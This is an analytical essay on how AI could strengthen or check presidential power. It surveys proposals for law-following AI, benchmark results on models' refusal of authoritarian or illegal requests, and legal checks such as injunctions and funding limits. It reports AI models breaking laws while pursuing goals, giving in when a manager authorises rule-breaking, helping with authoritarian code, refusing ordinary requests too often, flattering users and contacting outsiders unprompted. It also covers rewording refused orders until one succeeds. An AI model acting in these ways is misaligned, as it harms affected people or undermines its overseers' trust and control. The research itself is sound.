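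In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with fellow law professor Goldsmith, Rozenshtein describes a system in which officials would have to clear each decision with an AI "oracle" before putting it into effect, and AI could decide some cases itself. His rough guess is that deciding individual cases, such as benefit claims, makes up 99% of the executive branch's work by volume. He says agencies could already build a model to score every asylum application, and a president could tune it to be as strict or as generous as he liked.

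The president could apply one set of priorities across agencies even if their AI systems were unconnected. The White House could write the president's preferences into one document and send it to ten agencies, and each could add it to the instructions of its own language model. The models would interpret the document somewhat differently, as ten officials would, and older, specialized software would be harder to adapt. Even so, merging the systems would add little.

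An oracle might also harm the donors without any unlawful order. If the president often attacked the opposing party's donors in public, a model trained on his statements might learn to rate cases against them as urgent. Officials would then have no instruction to refuse or leak, and a court might struggle to identify who made the decision.

Goldsmith doubts that the government could build such a system in the next three to five years, or that a model could learn preferences as unstable as President Trump's. His example is a US strike on a boat in September 2025, in which a military commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein replies that the AI only has to predict the president's wishes better than officials do. He expects it to help least with prominent decisions like this one, where the people around the president already think hard about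 what he wants. He concedes that a complete system may take a long time, but argues that making the executive even 10% more powerful would be a very big change.

Goldsmith also suggests that a president might prefer several oracles, such as one trained on the views of a trusted defense secretary. Rozenshtein thinks this would still strengthen presidential control. He is probably right about ordinary policy, since the president chooses and can dismiss the secretary. But each additional person whose judgment shapes an oracle might object to an unlawful plan.

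### One model in the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects a greater change from information moving up to the president than from preferences moving down to the agencies. DiNapoli imagines a single model for the president's use. The president would put questions to a central hub connected to several AI agents, each with access to classified and unclassified data. The agents might correspond to departments, such as State and the Treasury, or to tasks, such as legal analysis. Keeping their data separate would stop one agent's invented facts from reaching the others.

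This separation would protect the president from errors without limiting what the president could do to others, because the president controls the hub. Separation between the agencies would matter more, because the model could use only the information they sent. However, agencies can send copies of their records without merging their systems, as they did for the citizenship checks.

DiNapoli notes that most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not follow. The Constitution's limits on searches would still apply. Congress could also refuse to fund the model unless the president's questions and its answers were recorded.

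On its own, this model would remove less resistance than Rozenshtein's, because it would advise a president who still needed people to carry out orders. But if it could read every agency's activity logs, it could show the president who was resisting. It might also mislead the president, since AI models tend to flatter their users, a risk DiNapoli acknowledges.

### AI that answers to one person

Forethought considers more capable AI that could replace most human staff and soldiers. Even dictators now depend on many people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people can withdraw their help. A leader whose AI workforce put the leader's orders first would no longer need those people's loyalty.

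According to the report, AI probably won't be so loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make government and military systems follow the law. But leaders have an obvious reason to demand loyalty, and they could use a war or other emergency as an excuse to deploy the systems quickly. In one of the report's scenarios, the armed forces buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first, and the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president demands AI that puts presidential directives first and has only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the president replaces human staff with AI and the courts allow it. Resignations that would have crippled an agency staffed by people might then have little effect.

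Separate systems would not help in either scenario if they all put the leader's orders first.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes four things the public could lose when AI replaces officials. The first is refusal. Officials have their own moral views, may fear prosecution under a later president, and have some legal protection if they refuse to break the law. AI systems have no such reasons to refuse unless their designers build in a substitute.

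The public would also lose the information that officials leak. It learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, for example, because people inside the government spoke up. The government will want AI that keeps its secrets, so officials might give their most controversial work to AI. IRS employees have a legal duty to report a president's audit requests, but even that duty would not apply to an AI system.

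AI systems have sometimes tried to report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) discusses WhistleBench, a test of how likely a model is to send information to outsiders without being told to. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to destroy evidence of crimes. As the agent, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. A government could avoid this behavior by choosing another model or having its supplier train it out. It would have a respectable reason, because a mistaken report could reveal real secrets.

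The third loss is time for review. AI could open audits of thousands of donors before any of them had found a lawyer, and a court can do much less about harm that has already happened. Finally, it may become harder to prove who was responsible. If a government's AI agent broke into an opposition politician's email, investigators might not be able to tell that the government had sent it.

Automation could help investigators because an AI system can log every instruction it receives, whereas managers can instruct people in conversation and leave no record. An inspector general who could read the logs of all ten agencies would notice the same list of donors in each. But agencies can delete logs or turn logging off, and an inspector whom the president can dismiss may never see the logs.

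### Whether automation could tie a president's hands

Automation might instead make the bureaucracy harder for a president to control. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) accepts Trump's complaint that the bureaucracy is slow and unaccountable, but its title claims that AI is making the problem permanent.

A president can dismiss the official who wrote a rule for selecting cases, but the rule will keep operating until someone finds it in the software and changes it. A model trained on ten years of an agency's decisions will tend to reproduce the patterns in them, including those a new president was elected to change. If the agency has also dismissed the staff who understood the software, it may have to ask a contractor what the system does. The local versions of the VA's health records software show that customized software can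 remain in use long after decisions to replace it.

This argument is strongest for specialized software trained on old records. General-purpose language models are easier to redirect, and the State Department replaced one within three days. A president may therefore gain control over work that agencies give to language models but struggle to change older systems.

Entrenched routines are also a poor safeguard against unlawful orders, because they obstruct lawful changes just as much. A president who wants to use an existing routine, such as an audit, against opponents may not need to change it.

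### AI designed to refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes restoring the possibility of refusal with AI designed to reject unlawful instructions, including those from the institution that deploys it. Law-following AI would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. If an agency told it to find unpaid taxes, for example, it would not hack into a company's computers to look for them.

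The proposal borrows from the law on human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique, explains that this law assumes people who act for others still have their own duty to obey the law. Otherwise, an employer could benefit from crimes by having someone else commit them.

In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) think law-following AI may be most important for governments. Courts often cannot hold officials liable for the harm they cause, and presidents can pardon those who commit crimes. These weaknesses matter even more with AI, which does not fear prison or disgrace. Workshop participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would control private AI, but few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI less than its human staff.

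Law-following AI has to judge what is legal, and one method is to predict what a court would decide. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that a court would find an order unlawful. It will refuse the order if its designers set the threshold for refusal at 10%, but obey if they set it at 50%. A low threshold may block a good deal of lawful work. For example, an overcautious autonomous weapon might refuse to attack a lawful target and leave friendly troops in danger. Someone also has to decide whether the AI should follow the exact words of a law or its purpose, which judges disagree about.

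Better legal reasoning will help with some of this. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while an earlier model earned at best a B in 2022. But many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a clerk does little damage by looking up one donor's public records, but AI that looks up every donor's records each night might do a lot without breaking any existing law.

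Who interprets the law for a government AI may matter more than how well the AI reasons. If an agency configured its AI to follow the attorney general's opinions, as Executive Order 14215 requires of employees, the AI would refuse the donor plan only if the attorney general considered it unlawful. An AI that predicted court decisions could reach a different conclusion, but the president would probably object that software should not overrule the government's chief lawyer. Congress could settle the matter by statute, though Rozenshtein doubts it would have the votes to override a veto.

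The president may also be able to remove the restriction. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes that the government verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any power. This would detect a restriction that an administrator could remove with a new instruction, but it would not stop the agency from later retraining an open model, asking its supplier for an unrestricted version, or switching to another company. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, a supplier that trains limits into its model also risks exclusion.

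Developers can fairly easily change how obedient their models are. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested twelve models and classed about 58% as fully compliant with users' instructions. One model changed category with a new release, which suggests that compliance is largely a design choice. The paper also found that compliant models were easy both to stop and to exploit. A government that makes its AI harder to misuse may therefore also make it harder to control when it malfunctions.

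Refusal training can restrain a government, but it can also serve one. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian censorship reappears in what some models refuse, and reports that refusal rates differed by about 62 percentage points between its China-related and foreign cases. A president who influenced how suppliers trained their models might get AI that refused to help the president's critics.

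### What current models refuse

Tests of current models suggest that many refuse openly authoritarian requests but fail to detect a harmful purpose in ordinary work. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 requests, such as one to build a surveillance system to suppress protests. The requests had six levels of difficulty, from a plain question to a routine programming task on software with an authoritarian purpose. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted 4 or more as resistance.

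Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. All five models, however, complied almost every time on the programming tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behavior without questioning what the database was for. Hall had not yet checked the scores against human judgments or submitted the work for peer review. But if the result is broadly right, an AI coding tool would probably help an agency engineer add the list of donors to the audit software.

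*I must delete the evidence* tested a clearer kind of crime, though a chief executive, rather than an official, gave the orders. It ran the scenario ten times with each model. The results were similar for developers whose models were in both tests.

| Developer | Direct authoritarian requests resisted, according to Hall | Illegal orders refused in *I must delete the evidence* |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All (Claude Opus 4.6) | Consistently (Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4) |
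| xAI | About half (Grok 4) | 5 of 10 (Grok 4) |
| DeepSeek | A little over 20% (V3.2) | 1 of 10 (V3.2) |

An official who wanted an obedient model could use results like these to choose one.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with 576 English requests for help in shifting power, plus 192 for comparison. On average, the models refused 3% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 24% of requests to take power from someone else. For this last kind of request, the refusal rate rose from 14% when the target was an individual to 41% when it was a whole society. The models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%.

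These rates don't measure how often AI would obey an unlawful order. None of the requests involved illegal means, so helping with many of them may have been reasonable. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and judged only the first answer. The odds of refusing a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter in a heavily automated government where AI agents may pass instructions to one another. The researchers note that this difference could encourage agents to pose as humans.

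Several tests in business settings are closer to the donor plan, because the instructions look ordinary and only the circumstances make them illegal. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents run a simulated company, with access to email and customer records, and receive ordinary instructions that would lead them to break European Union law. According to Newswav's *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, followed the law in 54% of the scenarios and the worst in 7%.

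*Evaluating Contextual Illegality* reports more encouraging results. It tested models on actions such as trading stock or editing documents, which become unlawful in circumstances such as a pending investigation. The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones, but results varied greatly between models and scenarios, so an agency could not assume that its own model would recognize illegality from context. The two tests used different laws and tasks, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

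A superior's approval may make AI even less likely to refuse. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that every model tested followed a rule much less often when a manager authorized breaking it. Government staff receive nearly all their instructions from managers, so this is a serious weakness in AI that is supposed to refuse some of those instructions.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating official rules as binding when they should not. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help users get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and the models refused about 75% of the time. If a president imposed an unlawful rule on benefit claims, the agencies' AI might enforce it while the claimants' own AI refused to help them avoid it.

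The leading developers have published rules that should prevent much of this help. Martorell and colleagues note that, under these rules, Anthropic's models should not help concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's should not erode civic participation. Hall's programming tests suggest that models do not reliably follow such rules when a task's purpose appears only in the surrounding code.

Published rules are an even weaker guide to government versions, because outsiders often cannot test them. Anthropic itself could not directly see how the military used Claude Gov. A rule for a government version would be much more useful if Congress or an independent inspector could check whether the model followed it.

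### Whether several law-following systems would help

If refusal depends on how each model was built, buying AI from several developers might restore some of the protection that separate staffs provide. The benefit depends on whether an order needs the approval of every system or only one. Suppose five systems each have an independent 75% chance of refusing an unlawful order. The next table shows the chance that the order goes ahead in each case.

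| Arrangement | Chance that the order goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One system | 25% |
| Five systems, and any one can carry out the order | 76% |
| Five systems, and a majority must approve | 10% |
| Five systems, and all must approve | 0.1% |

Using several different AI systems makes an unlawful order easier to carry out if the president can choose whichever one will comply, but much harder if every system has a veto. Most agencies buy AI on terms closer to the first arrangement, since they can usually switch suppliers. Giving every system a veto would also block more lawful orders. If five systems each wrongly refused 5% of lawful orders, independently of one another, together they would block about 23%.

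The systems are also unlikely to fail independently. Developers train their models on many of the same texts, and a government could require every system to follow the same attorney general's opinion. In *PowerBench*, all 24 models refused power grabs more often than requests that would only reduce someone's power, which suggests that models from different companies share at least some tendencies. If all five systems accept the same false legal argument, they constrain the executive no more than one system would.

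Officials can also easily reword an order and try again after an AI system refuses it. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting past the system, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. A human auditor who received the same improper request 20 times would have good reason to call an inspector general, but an AI system with no memory of earlier requests would treat each one as new.

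Separation could even make the donor plan harder for law-following AI to detect. The tax agency's system would receive a list of taxpayers, and the benefits agency's system would receive a list of claims to review. Neither would have a record of the same names going to eight other agencies. Forethought describes a similar problem, misuse that becomes visible only over many sessions, and recommends that developers log activity and review it for patterns. An independent reviewer could do this across all ten agencies' logs without merging the systems, but would need a legal right to see the logs.

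Separately built AI systems combined with an outside reviewer could constrain a president in a way that separate systems alone do not. The value of this arrangement would depend on who could abolish it. If an executive order required it, another order could end it the same day. If a statute required it, a president who ignored it would be breaking the law, but someone would have to persuade a court to act before the AI finished the work.

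## What courts and statutes stop, and how quickly

Courts sometimes act within hours. On February 7, 2025, nineteen states sued to keep the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) out of the Treasury's payment systems, and a federal judge in New York issued a temporary order early the next morning. But DOGE staff had already been inside the systems, and the states knew to sue because the press had reported their access. The donors would need a similar warning, and a law that someone was able and willing to enforce.

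### Who can enforce the law

The table lists the main legal checks on an order to use agency AI against a president's opponents. The president cannot dismiss judges or members of Congress, but several of the checks also rely on prosecutors or investigators whom the president can dismiss.

| Instrument | What it does | Who enforces it | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act | Lets a court set aside unlawful agency action | People the action harms, through federal judges | No |
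| Limits on appropriated money | Forbid spending for a stated purpose | Congress's auditors report violations, and the Justice Department can prosecute | Auditors no, prosecutors yes |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce civilian law | The Justice Department, and judges in some civil suits | Prosecutors yes, judges no |
| Inspectors general | Investigate agencies and report to Congress | The inspectors and their staff | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
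| Congressional inquiry | Demands documents and testimony | Committees, which usually need the Justice Department to prosecute a refusal | Members no, prosecutors yes |

The donors themselves could most easily use the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside agency action that is unlawful or that the agency cannot reasonably explain. The act does not cover the president's own decisions, so challengers sue the agencies that carry them out and must normally show that each agency has taken a final action. MeriTalk reported that in the Anthropic case, Judge Lin ruled against eight civilian agencies that had issued final orders, including the Treasury and Homeland Security. The government won on the same claim for five others, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, where the record did not establish a final action.

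The donors would have serious trouble meeting this requirement. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission had not taken a final action when it issued a complaint against an oil company, even though the company then had to defend itself. Opening an audit is an even more preliminary step. Another statute generally bars suits to stop the government from assessing or collecting a tax. The donors could claim instead, as Anthropic did, that the government was retaliating against them for their views, but they would need evidence of its motive. They would also have to show that they were targets. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance but could not show that the government had intercepted their calls.

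Congress can also forbid agencies to spend money on a particular purpose. For about a decade, its annual funding laws have barred the IRS from targeting citizens for exercising their First Amendment rights, so the tax part of the donor plan would probably violate a spending limit. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available can go to prison, but the Justice Department seems never to have prosecuted anyone for it. The Government Accountability Office can report a violation, and the president cannot dismiss its head. General-purpose AI makes violations harder to find. An agency that has already paid for a language model spends almost nothing extra to run a list of donors through it, so an auditor might see no unusual purchase.

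The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against rebellions and some other obstructions of federal law, largely on the president's judgment. The 1878 act does not bind National Guard troops under a governor's command. Other statutes let the armed forces provide civilian police with equipment and with information collected during normal operations. A military AI system could perhaps pass on leads about the donors without any soldier meeting a donor. In September 2025 Judge Charles Breyer found that the administration had violated the act in Los Angeles. He ruled 87 days after the president ordered the Guard's deployment, and an appeals court soon put the ruling on hold.

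Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can read their records, so they may be the most likely to notice the same list of names in several systems. They cannot order an agency to stop. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the notice to Congress that the law requires. Eight months later a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

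Congressional committees can investigate without the president's permission and publish what they find. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress usually has to either ask the Justice Department to prosecute or file a civil lawsuit, which is slow. Members of the minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas. In July 2026, well over a year after DOGE entered the Treasury's systems, two Democratic senators were still writing to the Treasury secretary for details, according to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access*.

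### Whom a ruling protects and whom it can punish

Until recently, a judge who found a presidential policy unlawful could often block it for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which arose from an order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that these universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts. An injunction should go no further than needed to give complete relief to the people who sued. If 50 of 3,000 donors sued, the agencies might remain free to pursue the other 2,950.

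Donors could get around this limit by suing as a class. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a class of affected children. The Court also left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges cancel an agency's action for everyone. The court in Washington canceled the notice for SAVE, the citizenship-checking system, on that basis. *CASA* made little difference to Anthropic because the company was the only target of the president's order, and protecting it meant stopping the ban at every agency it had sued.

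The threat of punishment is weaker against a president than against anyone else. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Judges may not examine a president's motives to decide whether an act was official. A president who asked the IRS for the audits would break the 1998 law against such requests, but could argue that supervising the agency is an official act.

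Officials who pass on the list or open the audits do not share this immunity, but the president can pardon them for federal crimes, even before anyone charges them. A pardon cannot cover state crimes. It also cannot cover future crimes, so officials would have to act first and trust the president to pardon them later, and some might take that risk.

Judges also defer to the executive more readily on national security. In the Anthropic dispute, the D.C. Circuit held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's job. The court had agreed to expedite the case but took 129 days to rule after oral argument, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse timeline.

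The government also made an argument for deference that could apply to almost any AI. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department could not evaluate them as it would hardware. Lin ruled against the government anyway. If other judges accepted the argument, an agency could face less review by using AI that nobody understands.

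### Days from order to ruling

The next table compares the Anthropic order with two orders about data. On January 20, 2025, Trump established DOGE, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) began giving its staff access to federal employees' records. That March he ordered agencies to help states check voters' citizenship, which led to the expansion of SAVE. The OPM dates come from MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* and Privacy Daily's *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data* (2025), and the date of the SAVE ruling from Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026). All figures are days after each order.

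| Order | Compliance | Interim relief | Ruling on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop Anthropic (February 27, 2026) | 0 to 3 at the fastest agencies, 220 at Defense | 27 in California, refused in Washington on day 40 | 181 for Anthropic, 210 for the government |
| Establish DOGE (January 20, 2025) | 0 to 45 for access to OPM's systems | 140 | 638, with the remedy still undecided |
| Check voters' citizenship (March 25, 2025) | 37 to 67 | None before the merits ruling | 454, later suspended by the Supreme Court |

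In each case, at least some agencies had carried out the order before a court intervened. The 27 days in the first row slightly overstate the court's speed, because Lin gave the government another week to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Some related lawsuits have moved even more slowly. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge in Washington still could not decide a case about DOGE's access to data at the Labor and Health departments, partly because it was unclear who employed the DOGE workers.

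Technology did little to slow OPM. Its former chief information officer testified that it could fulfill new access requests within minutes, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*. OPM let 20 DOGE associates into at least 14 systems, nearly always as administrators, and temporarily cut off its own career database administrators. New staff are supposed to complete security training before they get access, but one senior adviser got access in January 2025 and finished the training in April 2026, months after his access had ended. Enforcing the training rule could have created a useful delay.

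The delay in the court case may have done less harm than it could have. OPM investigated in May and June 2026 and found no evidence that DOGE staff had sent the plaintiffs' information outside OPM's systems. But OPM was investigating itself, more than a year after it had granted DOGE staff access.

### Whether technical delay gives courts time

The modest case for separation is that technical delay will sometimes hold up an unlawful order until a court can act. NASA, which was still reviewing its systems in early March 2026, may be an example. Lin's injunction came on day 27, well before the six-month deadline, and when she made her final ruling, there was still no proof that NASA had taken a final action. This is thin evidence, because NASA may have been waiting out of caution, and nobody has shown that a quicker switch was possible or that NASA kept using Claude because of the injunction.

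A much longer delay at the Defense Department helped Anthropic very little. The department was still removing Claude when both courts ruled, but neither court found a legal reason to make the department keep using it.

Divided authority provides a better example, because states were able to refuse a Justice Department request for voter records and make the department go to court. The department asked 49 states for detailed records to check against federal data, according to RadarOnline's *Trump's Nationwide Voter Purge Plan Struck Down in Court* (2026). RadarOnline is a tabloid, but it cites court records. At least 18 states had complied when a judge struck down the policy on October 9, 2026, so as many as 31 may still have been withholding their records.

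Delay also helps only if the people affected know about the plan before it takes effect. Suppose engineers need 60 days to prepare the agencies' software for the donor plan, and a court needs 27 days to grant an injunction. If the president announces the plan at the start, the donors can sue that day and stop it 33 days before the software is ready. If they learn of it only when the audits begin, the 60-day delay does not help them.

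How much an injunction prevents also depends on how fast the agency works. If staff opened 20 audits a day, an injunction after 27 days would spare 2,460 of 3,000 donors, while one after 140 days would spare only 200. If AI opened all 3,000 audits on the first night, neither injunction would prevent any audit from starting, though either might stop the agency from finishing them. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question how courts can keep interim relief effective when government acts faster than judges can.

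### Whether agencies obey the rulings

In July 2025 The Washington Post examined 337 lawsuits to estimate how often the administration resisted court rulings. Courts had ruled against the administration in 165 of them, and in 57 of those, or about 35%, officials were accused of defying or frustrating the court's oversight. The accusations included ignoring orders, withholding evidence and giving false information. The share of proven violations was presumably lower.

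In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, published a narrower but more direct count, listing 96 orders that he said immigration authorities had violated in 74 cases. Judges compiled the list quickly from their own cases during an unusual surge of arrests in one state, so it is a poor guide to how other agencies behave.

Administration officials generally deny defying the courts and accuse judges of exceeding their authority. They sometimes dispute what a judge ordered. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, and the planes continued. Government lawyers argued that only his later written order was binding, and that it did not cover people who had already left the country. An agency ordered to stop running a list of donors through its AI could stop but make a similar argument for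 using the results it already had.

The government's record of compliance is better in the three disputes in the table. OPM withdrew DOGE's access, and DHS suspended the expanded SAVE for about three months. The government operated under Lin's preliminary injunction for more than five months, although civilian agencies could comply without buying Claude again.

Judge Denise Cote, who heard the OPM case, nevertheless refused to treat it as over. She found that the government had not shown it would avoid doing the same thing again, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*. The government said it had improved its procedures, but MeriTalk quotes Cote as writing that "even the most rigorous procedures cannot secure compliance by those willing to disregard them."

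A judge can fine or jail officials for contempt if they disobey an order, but the marshals who would arrest them work for the Justice Department. The president can also pardon criminal contempt, though probably not civil contempt, which ends when the official complies. The judge must also be able to detect the disobedience. It was easy to find out that the planes had landed, but a judge who ordered an agency to stop its AI from using a list of names might have to rely on the agency's own account of its logs.

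### What Congress could require in advance

Congress could reduce the need for fast lawsuits by requiring agencies to get permission before they use AI for certain work. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether lawmakers should have to approve individual systems for particular functions. They also suggest conditions on what agencies buy, such as requiring AI systems to automatically update congressional committees or comply with court orders.

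It would be impractical for Congress to approve every system. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, and those alone would take about three years if Congress approved one on each of 150 working days a year. Congress could approve whole categories instead, but permission for "selecting tax returns for audit" would cover the software in the donor plan. To make an approval useful, Congress would also have to specify which data the system may use and who may change its selection rules.

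The wording of the law would also determine whether an AI system's supporters or its opponents needed the votes. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision alone. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. If agencies could use any AI system until Congress passed a law against it, a president could keep one with the support of only 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. If the law banned certain uses until Congress authorized them, a majority in either house could block a system by withholding authorization.

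A president would have good reason to veto the law that created such a ban. Gorsuch's warning about a two-thirds majority therefore applies to most proposals for controlling executive AI, but Congress has overcome this obstacle before. It enacted the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973 and overrode President Trump's veto of the annual defense bill in January 2021. President Clinton signed the 1998 restriction on audits as part of a larger reform of the IRS, and conditions on AI might similarly pass in a bill that the president wants for other reasons. Conditions in annual funding bills usually expire, though, so Congress would have to pass them again every year.

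Rules about procedure may be easier to defend in court than new limits on dismissing officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes three changes of this kind for AI:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each system used in an official action, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
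- An update that effectively changed the rule a system applies would have to go through the process for changing that rule.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy.

The dossier could show a judge when the audit software changed and what the agency had said it was for. The requirement for updates might catch a new selection rule but could miss a donor list that someone loaded into an unchanged system. The third change would help only if the auditors were independent, since an agency that followed the president's orders could also approve its own AI.

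More procedure would also slow lawful work. Caputo illustrates the existing burden with an air-pollution standard: regulators took three years to change one number, after processing 700,000 public comments. He expects AI audits to be less burdensome because an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions.

Caputo presents his proposals as changes in legal doctrine, so judges might adopt parts of them by interpreting the Administrative Procedure Act, without waiting for Congress to override a veto. For instance, a court could treat an AI system's instructions as part of the record that an agency must produce. But a judge could demand that record only in a case properly before the court, and the donors might have to wait for their audits to end to bring one.
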